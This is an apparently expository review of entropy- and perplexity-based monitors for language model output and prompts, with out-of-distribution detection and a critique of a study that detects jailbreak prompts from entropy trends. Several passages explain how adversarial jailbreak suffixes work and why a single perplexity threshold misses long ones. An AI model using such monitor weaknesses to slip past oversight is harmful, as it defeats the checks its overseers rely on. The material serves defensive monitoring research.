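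The difference in sampling method probably explains much of why entropy rose in one study and fell in the other. Cao and colleagues sampled from the full distribution, whereas Yang and colleagues cut off the least likely tenth at each step, which removes most of the rare tokens that send a base model off course. The tasks also differed, and neither team tested this explanation directly. Still, anyone setting a baseline should use the same sampling settings as the monitored system.

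New information can also reverse the trend. In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, a model working through a plan received a message about the state of its environment. The branching factor at the next step was higher when the message disrupted part of the plan than when it reported expected progress. The effect was small in heavily aligned models. An upward jump after a surprising result is normal for an agent that reads search results or error messages.

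### The stable entropy zone

In *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding*, Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model's entropy stays within a narrow, nearly flat band over good open-ended text. They ran the model over human-written text, averaged the entropy over a few preceding tokens to smooth out spikes, and computed the mean and standard deviation at each position. The normal range, which they called the "stable entropy zone", extends 1.5 standard deviations either side of the mean and contains about 87 per cent of the values for human-written text. For GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia, it was about 2 nats wide.

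Arora and colleagues fitted straight lines to the mean curves and described the slopes as near zero, but not all of them are small enough for a monitor to ignore. GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia had a slope of −0.0028 nats per token, a fall of 0.36 nats over the 128 tokens of a continuation. Meta's OPT had a slope of −0.0130 on Wikipedia, a fall of 1.7 nats over the same length. A steep drop in the first few tokens may account for much of that fall, since most of the curves had one. The summarisation model BART had a positive slope of 0.0071. The normal trend therefore varied in both sign and size, even among examples meant to show stability.

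Sampling methods that often took entropy below the zone tended to produce more repetition (a correlation of 0.96), and those that often took it above the zone tended to produce text with less in common with the real continuation (−0.93). The total rate of breaches had a correlation of −0.92 with Mauve, an automatic measure of how closely generated text resembles human text. These correlations compare sampling methods, each averaged over many outputs, so they don't show how well a breach identifies a single bad text. The zone would also make a poor alarm as it stands, because it is defined to leave out about 13 per cent of the values in human text.

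The effect of beam search, which looks for a highly probable output instead of sampling one, also depended on the task. Entropy collapsed when GPT-2 XL used it to continue an article. In translation and summarisation, where the source text largely determines the output, entropy mostly stayed inside the zone and the results were good.

### Why repetition drives surprisal down

The clearest downward trend comes from repetition. Once a sentence has appeared twice, another copy is a good prediction, and each further copy makes the next more probable. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) showed this by manually repeating a sentence and measuring the probability of one of its words, which rose with almost every repetition. If the model always chooses the most probable token, it may never leave the loop.

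Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, studied loops in models that write long chains of reasoning. They built 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division to many digits and logical paradoxes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62 per cent of them and Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 to 7 per cent. On an ordinary mathematics competition, no model looped on more than 10 per cent of the problems. Entropy dropped abruptly towards zero when a loop began. Just before loops of whole sentences, words such as "But" and "Wait" became more frequent. Entropy is typically high at these words, so it may rise briefly before the drop.

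An abrupt 2-nat drop would bring the slope of a 50-token window to about −0.06 nats per token, or four standard errors in the earlier illustration. But as with any jump, the slope would show the drop only while the window contained tokens from both before and after it, however long the loop went on.

A steep fall in entropy doesn't show that the repetition is a fault, either. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) compared two ways of getting Pythia, a family of small open models, to repeat text. In one, the model fell into a loop by itself after the opening of an ordinary sentence. In the other, the prompt contained the repeated sequence twice, so repeating it again was the natural continuation. Entropy ended up low in both cases, but it began higher and fell more sharply in the second. Tables, refrains and boilerplate code could well produce the same steep fall.

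### How length can imitate a trend

Averaging over replies of different lengths can produce a trend that no single reply has. Suppose that half of a model's replies stop at 100 tokens and have a constant entropy of 1 nat, while the other half run to 400 tokens at a constant 0.5 nats. The average over all replies still being written falls from 0.75 to 0.5 nats after token 100, because only the longer, lower-entropy replies remain.

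Reply length and entropy are correlated in practice. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) sampled 100 replies to each of 100 prompts per task and measured the correlation between a reply's length and its entropy per token. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, it was −0.27 in the base model and +0.38 in the instruction-tuned version. The correlation was higher in the instruction-tuned version in 11 of 12 such comparisons. Because only the longer replies remain at later positions, the average entropy curve can be pulled down in one model and up in another. Cheng and colleagues plot the number of replies still running beneath each entropy curve, so readers can see how many replies each average includes.

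Length has a different effect on the perplexity of whole prompts. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, studied harmful requests followed by a machine-generated string of odd tokens meant to stop the model from refusing. When they plotted perplexity against prompt length on logarithmic axes, the attacks lay along a falling line. A forum post, *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, reproduced the pattern with GPT-2 and showed that simple averaging could produce it.

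The simulation joins an ordinary request to a suffix of much higher perplexity. Request lengths vary around 14.5 tokens, with a perplexity of about 10, and suffix lengths stay close to 28 tokens, with a perplexity of about 25,000. If the request doesn't affect how surprising the suffix is, which is a big assumption, the log-perplexity of the whole prompt is

(n_r ln 10 + n_s ln 25,000) / (n_r + n_s)

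where n_r and n_s are the numbers of tokens in the request and the suffix. A 15-token request with a 28-token suffix has a perplexity of about 1,600. With a 200-token request the figure is 26, and with 1,000 tokens it is 12, hardly more than for the request alone. The simulated points lay almost exactly on top of the real ones. In the post's real data, too, attacks of nearly 1,000 tokens were hard to tell from the same requests without an effective suffix.

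The falling line compares different prompts, so it doesn't show the trend within one. Within each prompt, surprisal rises when the suffix begins. A filter with a single perplexity threshold would miss the long attacks, however strange their suffixes, because the ordinary text dilutes the suffix's effect on the prompt's average.

Output length complicates the use of the slope itself, as *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. The researchers tested whether a model given a plain question behaves more as it does when told to reason step by step or when told to give only the answer. Their score combined six features, including mean entropy, the slope of entropy over the output, and how often the answer stayed the same when the question was reworded. A positive score meant that the plain prompt produced behaviour closer to step-by-step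 reasoning. They tested two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained to reason at length (Thinking) and one trained to follow instructions (Instruct).

The combined score should have been near zero on arithmetic problems such as 8 × 6, which need no chain of reasoning, but it was +1.17 for the Thinking version. Singh and colleagues then regressed every feature on the logarithm of output length and kept only the residuals. The score dropped to +0.39, which was not statistically significant. The Instruct version's arithmetic score was not significant before the adjustment, and its marginal result afterwards was not significant once corrected for multiple tests. Because this control tested all six features together, it doesn't show how much of the false signal came from the slope.

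On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, the slope still separated the conditions after adjustment, with effect sizes of d = 1.13 for Thinking and 0.56 for Instruct (50 questions each). For each question, Singh and colleagues computed how much closer the plain prompt's slope was to the step-by-step slope than to the answer-only slope. They divided the mean of that quantity by its standard deviation to get d, so d doesn't measure a difference in average slope. The average adjusted slopes under the three prompts were almost the same.

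Noise could explain much of this result. The Thinking version's answer-only outputs had a median length of six tokens. If tokens are independent, a slope fitted to six of them has a standard error about 350 times that of a slope fitted to 300. Two long outputs would therefore have similar slopes, both close to zero, while the short output's slope could vary widely. If nearly all the variation came from the short outputs and was normally distributed, d would be about 1.3 even with no difference in average slope. Regressing on length doesn't solve this, because it adjusts the average slope but not the spread. The GSM8K result is therefore weak evidence that entropy slopes track reasoning.

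### Building a baseline by position and length

A usable baseline starts with a large set of ordinary outputs from the same model, with the same sampling settings and similar tasks. Genre matters too, as the poems showed, and a change of topic needs separate treatment. For each output, one computes the slope over the same window the monitor will use and records where that window ends. Position should count from the start of the scoring model's context, because cutting a document into blocks restarts the steep part of the curve in each block.

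The next step is to group the windows by position. Narrow groups make sense at the start, where the curve changes quickly, and much wider ones later on. Each group needs its own mean and standard deviation, so that a new slope b at position t gets the score

z = (b − μ_t) / σ_t

Here μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of normal slopes at that position. Percentiles are safer if the slopes have many extreme values. The stable entropy zone uses the same method on the level instead of the slope.

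How to adjust for length depends on when the monitor runs. During generation, the final length is unknown, so a reply at token 400 should be compared with normal replies that also reached token 400. An audit of finished texts can compare each one with others of similar total length. Outputs too short to fill the window should get no slope, because adjusting for length can't make a line fitted to six tokens reliable.

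Late positions need the most data because fewer replies reach them. If one reply in ten reaches token 1,000, getting 1,000 examples there takes 10,000 replies. Even with 1,000 replies in a group, only about 10 normal slopes will exceed a threshold set for a 1 per cent false positive rate, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 per cent. The false positive rate should then be checked at each position and length on a second set of ordinary outputs, because the overall rate can be correct even when there are far too many false alarms in the first 50 tokens.

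The correction can change which texts look odd. With the invented curve of 3 + 4/√t nats, a slope of −0.033 over the first 50 tokens scores zero. A flat series over the same tokens scores +2.3, which would trigger an alarm at the 5 per cent level.

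## How have likelihood and entropy been used to detect out-of-distribution text?

Out-of-distribution detection is the old problem of comparing a new text with a baseline of normal ones. The unusual text might be a restaurant review sent to a system built for legal documents, or a jailbreak prompt full of strange characters. The basic method is to fit a probability model to normal data, compute the likelihood of each new item, and flag items whose likelihood is too low. For text, the model is a language model and the log-likelihood is minus the sum of the surprisals, so low likelihood means high total surprisal. Long texts have higher totals simply because they contain more tokens, so many researchers divide by length and use perplexity instead.

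### When unfamiliar data looks more likely

Using low likelihood to detect out-of-distribution inputs can fail badly, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed with images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a model that computes exact image likelihoods, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN. Glow needed an average of 3.46 bits per pixel value for new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 for the house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 values, so the unfamiliar house numbers needed about 3,300 fewer bits per image.

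The researchers also found higher likelihoods for unfamiliar images when they trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and when they used two other kinds of image model. The effect didn't occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers didn't assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images. For a simplified version of Glow, the researchers could explain the gap by the means and variances of the two image sets and the curvature of the model's density. Repetitive text poses a similar problem because its surprisal is low.

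### Typicality tests

A year later, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed a fix in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, based on the difference between likely data and typical data. Suppose a model gives each of an image's 3,072 values an independent normal distribution with variance 1. The most likely image has every value at its mean. But a random draw from the model will almost always lie about 55 units from that point (the square root of 3,072), because so many small deviations add up. The density at the mean is about e^1,536 times higher than at a typical draw, but the model will almost never produce the image there. Similarly, the most probable string in the two-token model of Mudireddy and colleagues was an unbroken run of one token, but that string was not typical.

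The test therefore flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. For a batch of M items x_1 to x_M, it computes

ε̂ = | (1/M) Σ_m (−ln p(x_m)) − H |

where H is the model's entropy over whole items. Nalisnick and colleagues estimated H as the average of −ln p over the training data. To set a threshold, they drew many random batches of the same size from normal data that the model hadn't seen, and took the 99th percentile of the resulting values.

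The test also works with mean surprisal per token. The five normal texts in the earlier AUROC example had mean surprisals between 2.1 and 3.3 nats, with an average of 2.68. With a threshold of 0.65 nats, a single text passes if its mean surprisal is between 2.03 and 3.33, so all five pass. A text stuck in a loop, with a mean of 0.4, fails, although a filter for high perplexity would have ranked it as the most normal.

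In the image experiments, the test needed batches. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 per cent of house-number batches containing two images and all of those containing ten, with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. A monitor that judges one conversation at a time would have only one sample per batch. The test also can't detect unfamiliar data whose likelihoods match those of normal data. After training on celebrity faces, Glow gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same distribution of likelihoods as new faces, so no threshold could separate them.

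### Likelihood ratios

Another repair cancels out whatever makes an item easy for any model to predict. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) treat each item as a mixture of background, such as the black area around a handwritten digit, and content specific to the normal data. They train a second model, the background model, on the same data after randomly replacing some of the values, typically 10 to 20 per cent, which destroys much of the specific structure. The score is

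LLR(x) = ln p(x) − ln p₀(x)

where p is the model of normal data and p₀ is the background model. If both models find the background equally easy, it cancels, and a low score suggests unfamiliar content.

Suppose one language model is trained on contracts and another on general English. The figures below are invented, and the ratio per token is the general model's mean surprisal minus the contract model's.

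| Text | Surprisal, contract model (nats) | Surprisal, general model (nats) | Ratio per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contract | 2.0 | 2.8 | +0.8 |
| Recipe | 3.6 | 2.9 | −0.7 |
| One phrase repeated many times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The contract model's surprisal alone makes the repeated phrase look the most normal. The ratio places it between the contract and the recipe.

Ren and colleagues replaced plain likelihood with the likelihood ratio, which raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 on clothing versus handwritten digits and from 0.095 to 0.930 on CIFAR-10 versus house numbers. The handwritten digits had received high likelihoods because their images contain so much black. The share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood.

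The experiment closest to text used DNA, which has a four-letter alphabet. The researchers trained a model on ten long-known classes of bacteria and tried to detect 60 classes discovered after 2016, using fragments of 250 letters. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.626 and depended heavily on how many letters were G or C. The entropy of a classifier's predictions over the ten known classes had an AUROC of 0.634. The likelihood ratio reached 0.755, the best of the methods they compared but far below the image results.

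### Changes of style and changes of class

Arora, Huang and He (2021) extended the distinction between background and content to text in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. In a background shift, the style, genre or domain changes but the labels keep their meaning, such as when a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews receives reviews of local businesses. In a semantic shift, the text belongs to classes absent from the training data, such as when a classifier trained on five news topics receives an article on a sixth.

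They compared two detectors on 14 pairs of datasets, 12 with mainly background shift and two with mainly semantic shift. One detector used the perplexity of GPT-2 after fine-tuning (further training) on the normal data. The other fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model of similar size, to classify the normal data, and flagged a text when its highest class probability was low. Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background pairs, and classifier confidence did better on both semantic pairs.

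The table shows some of these results, along with four of the eight challenge sets, which researchers built to expose weaknesses in classifiers. The task in MNLI and RTE is to judge whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second.

| Normal data | Unfamiliar data | Perplexity AUROC | Classifier confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | Yelp business reviews | 0.987 | 0.575 |
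| MNLI | RTE | 0.680 | 0.765 |
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics (semantic) | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four classes of Wikipedia article | Ten other classes (semantic) | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| MNLI | Sentences built from templates (challenge) | 0.983 | 0.550 |
| MNLI | MNLI with "and true is true" added five times (challenge) | 0.196 | 0.516 |
| MNLI | Sentence pairs built from antonyms (challenge) | 0.045 | 0.553 |
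| Film reviews | The same reviews, edited to reverse the verdict (challenge) | 0.535 | 0.637 |

Classifier scores and perplexity can miss different kinds of change because they depend on different features of the text. A good classifier ignores features that don't help it choose a label, so it can miss a change of style. Perplexity averages over every token, so it reflects a change of style that runs through the whole text, but the few words that reveal a new class have little effect on the average.

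Both detectors generally failed on the challenge data. The perplexity scores for repetition and antonyms are far below 0.5, so these texts usually looked more normal than genuine examples. Reversing the score would turn 0.196 into 0.804. A two-sided test such as typicality might therefore catch some of these cases, but it would barely help detect the edited film reviews, because their perplexity hardly differed from the originals'.

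Perplexity can detect unfamiliar text without showing whether a classifier will be less accurate on it. It separated Yelp reviews from film reviews almost perfectly, but the classifier trained on film reviews was right about 94.4 per cent of the Yelp reviews, compared with 93.8 per cent of film reviews. For another pair, with RTE as the unfamiliar data, perplexity also separated the datasets well, with an AUROC of 0.946, but the classifier's accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points.

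### Perplexity as a sign of poor output

Similar doubts apply to models that write text. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC articles and computed the perplexity of the summaries it wrote for other sources. Perplexity separated informal Reddit stories from BBC articles fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.909. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it was 0.424, which is worse than chance. On nine translation test sets, the AUROC ranged from 0.343 to 0.657.

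The team also tested whether perplexity predicts quality. Crowdworkers rated summaries from 1 to 5, and the researchers computed Kendall's tau between low perplexity and high ratings across summaries. The correlation was 0.256 for BBC articles but only 0.068 for a set of casual dialogues. If each dataset supplied 100 rated summaries, as seems to be the case, each figure has a standard error of about 0.07. The second figure is then compatible with no relationship, and the drop is about twice its own standard error. The correlation also weakened with unfamiliarity under automatic measures of quality, and to a lesser extent in translation. Perplexity therefore seems to become a worse guide to quality when the input becomes unfamiliar.

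Their alternative detector uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents text internally. They averaged the embeddings over all tokens in a text to get a single list z, and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the mean μ of normal texts:

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal embeddings, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where normal texts vary little. If two uncorrelated dimensions have variances of 1 and 100, a deviation of 5 adds 25 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The researchers then subtracted the distance to a broad collection of web text, which plays the same role as a background model. On the summaries, this score had an AUROC of 0.958 for CNN and Daily Mail articles and at least 0.962 for the other four sources.

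Perplexity was still useful when combined with the embedding score. Across all rated summaries, perplexity had a tau of 0.300 with quality and the embedding score had a tau of 0.385. Adding the percentile ranks of the two scores raised tau to 0.415.

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, found that embedding distances can detect out-of-distribution text without fine-tuning. They used RoBERTa as released and treated posts from 20 Newsgroups, an archive of online discussions, as the normal data. At a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of normal posts, their detector wrongly accepted none of the texts from six other datasets and 1.2 per cent of film reviews from a seventh. The best fine-tuned version wrongly accepted 24.8 per cent of the texts from one of the six.

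The original model's AUROC fell from near-perfect to 0.550 when the normal and unfamiliar texts came from the same news dataset and differed only in topic. Ordinary fine-tuning on the classification task raised it to 0.877. The researchers explain that the original model's embeddings cluster by domain, while fine-tuning splits a domain into classes. The near-perfect scores therefore show how well the method detects a change of source, which many monitors would need to ignore.

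### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) returned to token probabilities in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. Their score is

S(x) = p_base(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

where the second model is a copy of the first with further training on the normal data. A high value suggests unfamiliar text. The justification comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem in statistics which shows that a likelihood ratio is the best possible test when the distributions of both normal and anomalous data are known. The anomalous distribution is unknown in practice, so every method has to make some assumption about it. Using likelihood alone amounts to assuming that anomalies are random strings, whereas using the base model assumes that they are ordinary language.

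With Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on 20 Newsgroups, the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000 against short film review sentences, while plain likelihood had 0.008. The gap exaggerates the ratio's benefit, because Zhang and colleagues computed the likelihood of whole texts without dividing by length. A 300-token post at 3 nats per token has a total surprisal of 900 nats. A 20-token sentence at 5 nats per token has a total of only 100 nats, so the model assigns it a far higher likelihood even though its average surprisal is higher. Perplexity would have avoided that particular error because it averages over tokens.

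The gain was smaller on CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant in which the unfamiliar requests come from the same domain as the normal ones. The AUROC rose from 0.821 for likelihood to 0.917 for the ratio, while a method that used the class labels reached 0.982. On spam, the ratio did much better than likelihood on the Enron email collection (0.991 against 0.721) but worse on text messages (0.866 against 0.960). Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers deliberately misspell words in text messages, so these anomalies don't resemble ordinary language, and the assumption behind the ratio fails.

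They also tried to detect questions outside a specialised model's field, using either the question or the model's answer. MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 for mathematics, answered a simple question about whether the US has nuclear power plants with pointless arithmetic. For separating general yes-or-no questions from mathematics problems, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.130, while the ratio for the answer given the question had an AUROC of 0.751. For a legal model facing the same general questions, the AUROC of the second ratio fell to 0.131, and the ratio for the answer scored without the question did best, at 0.888. A detector that works for one fine-tuned model can therefore rank questions in the wrong order for another.

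### Newer measures of unfamiliarity

High surprisal isn't always strange. After "I was born in", any particular village is improbable, but some improbable name has to follow. Graliński, Staruch and Jurkiewicz (2024) designed a measure for this problem in *Oddballness*. For a token with probability p_i, it adds up how far the probabilities of all the more likely tokens exceed it:

ξ(p_i) = Σ_j max(0, p_j − p_i)

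In Jurafsky and Martin's four-token example, "that" has a probability of 0.08. The other three tokens' probabilities exceed this by 0.36, 0.25 and 0.07, so its oddballness is the sum, 0.68. "All" scores zero, as the most likely token always does. If 100 tokens each have a probability of 0.01, each has an oddballness of zero. A token with the same probability scores 0.98 if a single alternative has the remaining 0.99. Surprisal is 4.61 nats in both cases. Subtracting entropy from surprisal also separates the two cases, giving zero in the first and 4.55 nats in the second.

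Graliński and colleagues used oddballness to find grammatical errors without training on labelled mistakes. They measured accuracy with F0.5, which combines the share of flagged words that are real errors with the share of errors found, giving more weight to the first. On English learners' essays, GPT-2 XL scored 40.5 out of 100 with oddballness and 38.9 with plain probability. On Czech, Mistral 7B scored 46.6 with oddballness and 41.9 with probability. Oddballness beat probability for every model and language they tried, but detectors trained on labelled errors did much better, reaching 72.9 on the English essays.

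Researchers also use perplexity to measure how unfamiliar a text is in studies of other questions. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, studied truthfulness probes, which try to tell from a model's internal activations or output probabilities whether a statement is true. They altered statements with typos, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish, and compared the probes' AUROC with the average perplexity of each altered dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, all three kinds of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple true-or-false statements, but their AUROC fell as perplexity rose.

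To check that perplexity was a reasonable proxy, the team used OLMo, a model with public training data. Its perplexity for a statement correlated strongly with how often the statement's word sequences occurred in that data. The link between perplexity and the probes' performance is less direct. It concerns averages over whole datasets, so it doesn't show that a probe is likely to be wrong about a particular statement just because the statement's perplexity is high.

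Unfamiliar text is harder to define when the normal data is already very diverse. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested Pythia-160M, a small model trained on the Pile, a large mixture of text that includes web pages, books and code. Perplexity averaged an AUROC of 0.776 across five unfamiliar sources, with 0.992 for tweets but 0.483 for a set of reports. Mahalanobis distance averaged only 0.678, perhaps because a single mean describes such varied text poorly. A new method based on attention pooling, which weights some tokens more than others when combining them, averaged 0.867. However, its false positive rate at a 95 per cent true positive rate was 56 per cent, only slightly better than perplexity's 59 per cent.

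Detectors of machine-written text usually treat low perplexity, rather than high, as suspicious. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that GPT-2 and similar models give machine-written text lower perplexity than human writing, so perplexity detectors reverse the usual score. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that likelihood alone wrongly flagged informal human writing. The AUROC for this unwanted separation was 0.78, and it dropped to 0.51, about chance, when a likelihood ratio was used instead. However, the ratio was less able to recognise text from a range of generators.

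### Do any of these detectors use a trend?

None of the detectors described above uses a trend. Perplexity, typicality and likelihood ratios are level statistics because they start from a sum over tokens. The embedding methods reduce each text to a single point, and oddballness scores tokens one at a time. Haller and colleagues report slopes, but these describe how a probe's performance changes with perplexity across datasets. A trend-based detector may exist elsewhere in the literature, but the standard methods don't include one.

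A trend measure based on the log-likelihood ratio would be easy to build. The ratio is the sum of the per-token differences between two models' log-probabilities, so a line could be fitted to those differences. Subtracting one model's log-probabilities from the other's might also remove some of the effect of topic.

The closest existing statistic comes from membership inference, which tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) treats a text's surprisals as a series and measures, among other things, how fast they fall with position. Average surprisal differed clearly between training texts and unseen texts over the first 100 tokens, but less so over the last 100. This is probably because a model can predict a memorised text almost from the start but needs some context to predict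 a new one, so surprisal falls more steeply in the new text. The slope can therefore help show whether a text is familiar, even when the model stays the same, but the mean over the first 100 tokens would reveal much of the same difference.

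## Does the entropy trend across a prompt reveal a jailbreak attempt?

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) tested trend statistics on jailbreak prompts in *What Intermediate Layers Know*. They ran three open models on harmful and harmless prompts and measured how entropy changed from the first token to the last. Statistics that track whether entropy rises or falls usually separated the two groups better than mean entropy did. This is the closest published test of the idea behind a slope alarm, although it measures each trend over a whole prompt rather than a sliding window. The result depends heavily on which harmless prompts are used for comparison, and differences in the prompts' openings and lengths could explain much of it.

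### Reading entropy partway through a model

A model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores to probabilities. The logit lens applies these same two operations to the hidden state after each intermediate layer. This gives a next-token distribution, with its own entropy, for every layer and position.

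A 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, introduced the technique with GPT-2. After the words "model with 175", the model's earlier layers predicted "million", which later layers replaced with a comma. According to the post, the lens works because each layer adds a change to its input and training favours small changes, so hidden states stay in roughly the same format throughout. But some information appears only late. When the text repeated a phrase ending in "plasma", the model predicted "plasma" only in its very last layers. Entropy at a middle layer can therefore be high for a token that the final layer predicts confidently.

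The lens is less reliable in early layers, where it often gives gibberish or high-entropy distributions, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that, in one model, the lens favoured some tokens over others until the end of the network. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that the lens shows what information is present at a layer, which may differ from what the model uses or later predicts. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge the distortion and suggest repeating the work with a corrected lens.

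The original post normalised the hidden states before converting them. The formula in *What Intermediate Layers Know* doesn't include this step, though the code may well do so. Without normalisation, scaling up a hidden state would make the distribution more concentrated, and so lower its entropy, even if the state's direction stayed the same.

### The models, prompts and trend statistics

Nikolenko and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B, which have 32, 36 and 28 layers. They measured entropy at eight roughly evenly spaced layers in each, including the first and last. Their main results come from a layer about 69 per cent of the way through (layer 22 in Llama, 25 in Qwen and 19 in Gemma), because this depth performed best on average across the three models.

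The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The main harmless prompts came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot requests, and the benign part of WildJailbreak, a collection built for safety training. Pairing each harmful set with each of these harmless sets gave six pairs, with equal numbers of prompts from each set. A third harmless set, from JailbreakBench, served as a harder control.

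Many of the harmful prompts are plain requests with no trick to get past a refusal. The Llama and Gemma versions in the study are also base models, which have no refusal training. Nikolenko and colleagues didn't check whether any prompt produced a harmful reply. Their experiment is closer to a test of whether entropy separates harmful requests from harmless ones than a test of whether it detects jailbreaks.

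For each prompt and layer, they computed Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho between entropy and token position, and a statistic they call monotonicity. The main text defines monotonicity as the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moves in the "harmful direction", which is downward for Llama and Qwen and upward for Gemma. The appendix defines it as the sum of all upward changes divided by the sum of the absolute values of all changes.

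The published scores seem to follow the definition in the appendix. For example, the harmless prompt "Write an email that prompts a user for their login credentials" has a tau of −0.673. This matches −37/55, which fits a series of 11 entropies because 11 entropies form 55 pairs. They have only ten steps between them, so a share of steps would be a multiple of 0.1, but the reported monotonicity is 0.297. The choice of definition matters a lot for prompts of unequal length.

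### How well the trends separated the prompts

Averaged over the six pairs, monotonicity had an AUROC of 0.941 for both Llama and Qwen and 0.759 for Gemma. Tau's averages varied less across models, at 0.798 for Llama, 0.752 for Qwen and 0.796 for Gemma. Results varied widely between pairs. Monotonicity separated WildJailbreak's harmless prompts from AdvBench almost perfectly on Llama (0.999) and Qwen (1.000), while tau on Qwen was barely better than chance at separating UltraChat from StrongREJECT (0.541).

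Nikolenko and colleagues take tau's small variation between models as a sign of a property shared by different architectures. But they had reversed the score for Gemma, whose tau would have an AUROC of 0.204 in the direction used for Llama and Qwen. They estimated the direction on held-out data, so although the method needs no training in the usual sense, applying it to a new model would require labelled examples to determine whether harmful prompts have higher or lower tau.

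The appendix covers 24 statistics, including the least-squares slope. The table gives the AUROC for some of them, averaged over the six pairs, at the main layer and the last layer.

| Statistic | Llama, layer 22 | Llama, last layer | Qwen, layer 25 | Qwen, last layer | Gemma, layer 19 | Gemma, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 0.941 | 0.865 | 0.941 | 0.929 | 0.759 | 0.656 |
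| Kendall's tau | 0.798 | 0.724 | 0.752 | 0.749 | 0.796 | 0.553 |
| Slope | 0.838 | 0.863 | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.772 | 0.590 |
| Mean entropy | 0.663 | 0.912 | 0.861 | 0.919 | 0.657 | 0.638 |
| Mean of first three tokens | 0.773 | 0.880 | 0.920 | 0.915 | 0.819 | 0.630 |
| Mean of last three tokens | 0.573 | 0.800 | 0.544 | 0.754 | 0.536 | 0.622 |
| Standard deviation of entropy | 0.638 | 0.732 | 0.939 | 0.901 | 0.585 | 0.691 |
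| Maximum entropy | 0.712 | 0.576 | 0.665 | 0.652 | 0.842 | 0.844 |

These figures are probably slightly too high. None of the more than 500 AUROCs in the appendix is below 0.5, which would be very unlikely if every statistic had a fixed direction. The AUROC for tau at Gemma's last layer is 0.458 in the main text but 0.553 in the appendix. The appendix most likely uses whichever direction works better for each pair of datasets. This inflates the results for weak statistics most, but even a high average could combine pairs with opposite directions, and a single threshold wouldn't work for both.

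### Trend against level

The main text compares the entropy trend, measured by tau, with mean entropy on one pair of datasets, UltraChat and AdvBench, at the 69 per cent layer. Mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.669 on Llama, 0.889 on Qwen and 0.617 on Gemma, while tau's AUROC was between 0.793 and 0.826 on all three. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the useful signal is mainly in the trend.

The results in the appendix are more mixed. At the same layer, averaged over all six pairs, the standard deviation of entropy did as well as monotonicity on Qwen, and maximum entropy beat every trend statistic in the table on Gemma. Neither the standard deviation nor the maximum depends on token order. A trend statistic was clearly best only on Llama.

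At the last layer, the mean did about as well as the slope. It was better on Llama (0.912 against 0.863), slightly worse on Qwen (0.919 against 0.931), and better on Gemma, where both were weak (0.638 against 0.590). This layer matters most to most people who monitor entropy, because the lens there gives essentially the model's ordinary next-token distribution. Trends therefore beat the mean mostly at intermediate layers, and someone who has only the model's final probabilities would gain little from using a slope.

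Tau fell sharply at the last layer only on Gemma. On Qwen it hardly changed, and the slope was the same at both layers. The trend signal therefore doesn't always fade towards the end of the network, although the paper's abstract suggests it does.

### Does the slope mostly reflect how prompts begin?

A least-squares slope depends most on the tokens at the two ends of a prompt. If harmful and harmless prompts start with different entropy but end with similar entropy, their slopes will differ even if entropy doesn't change gradually in between.

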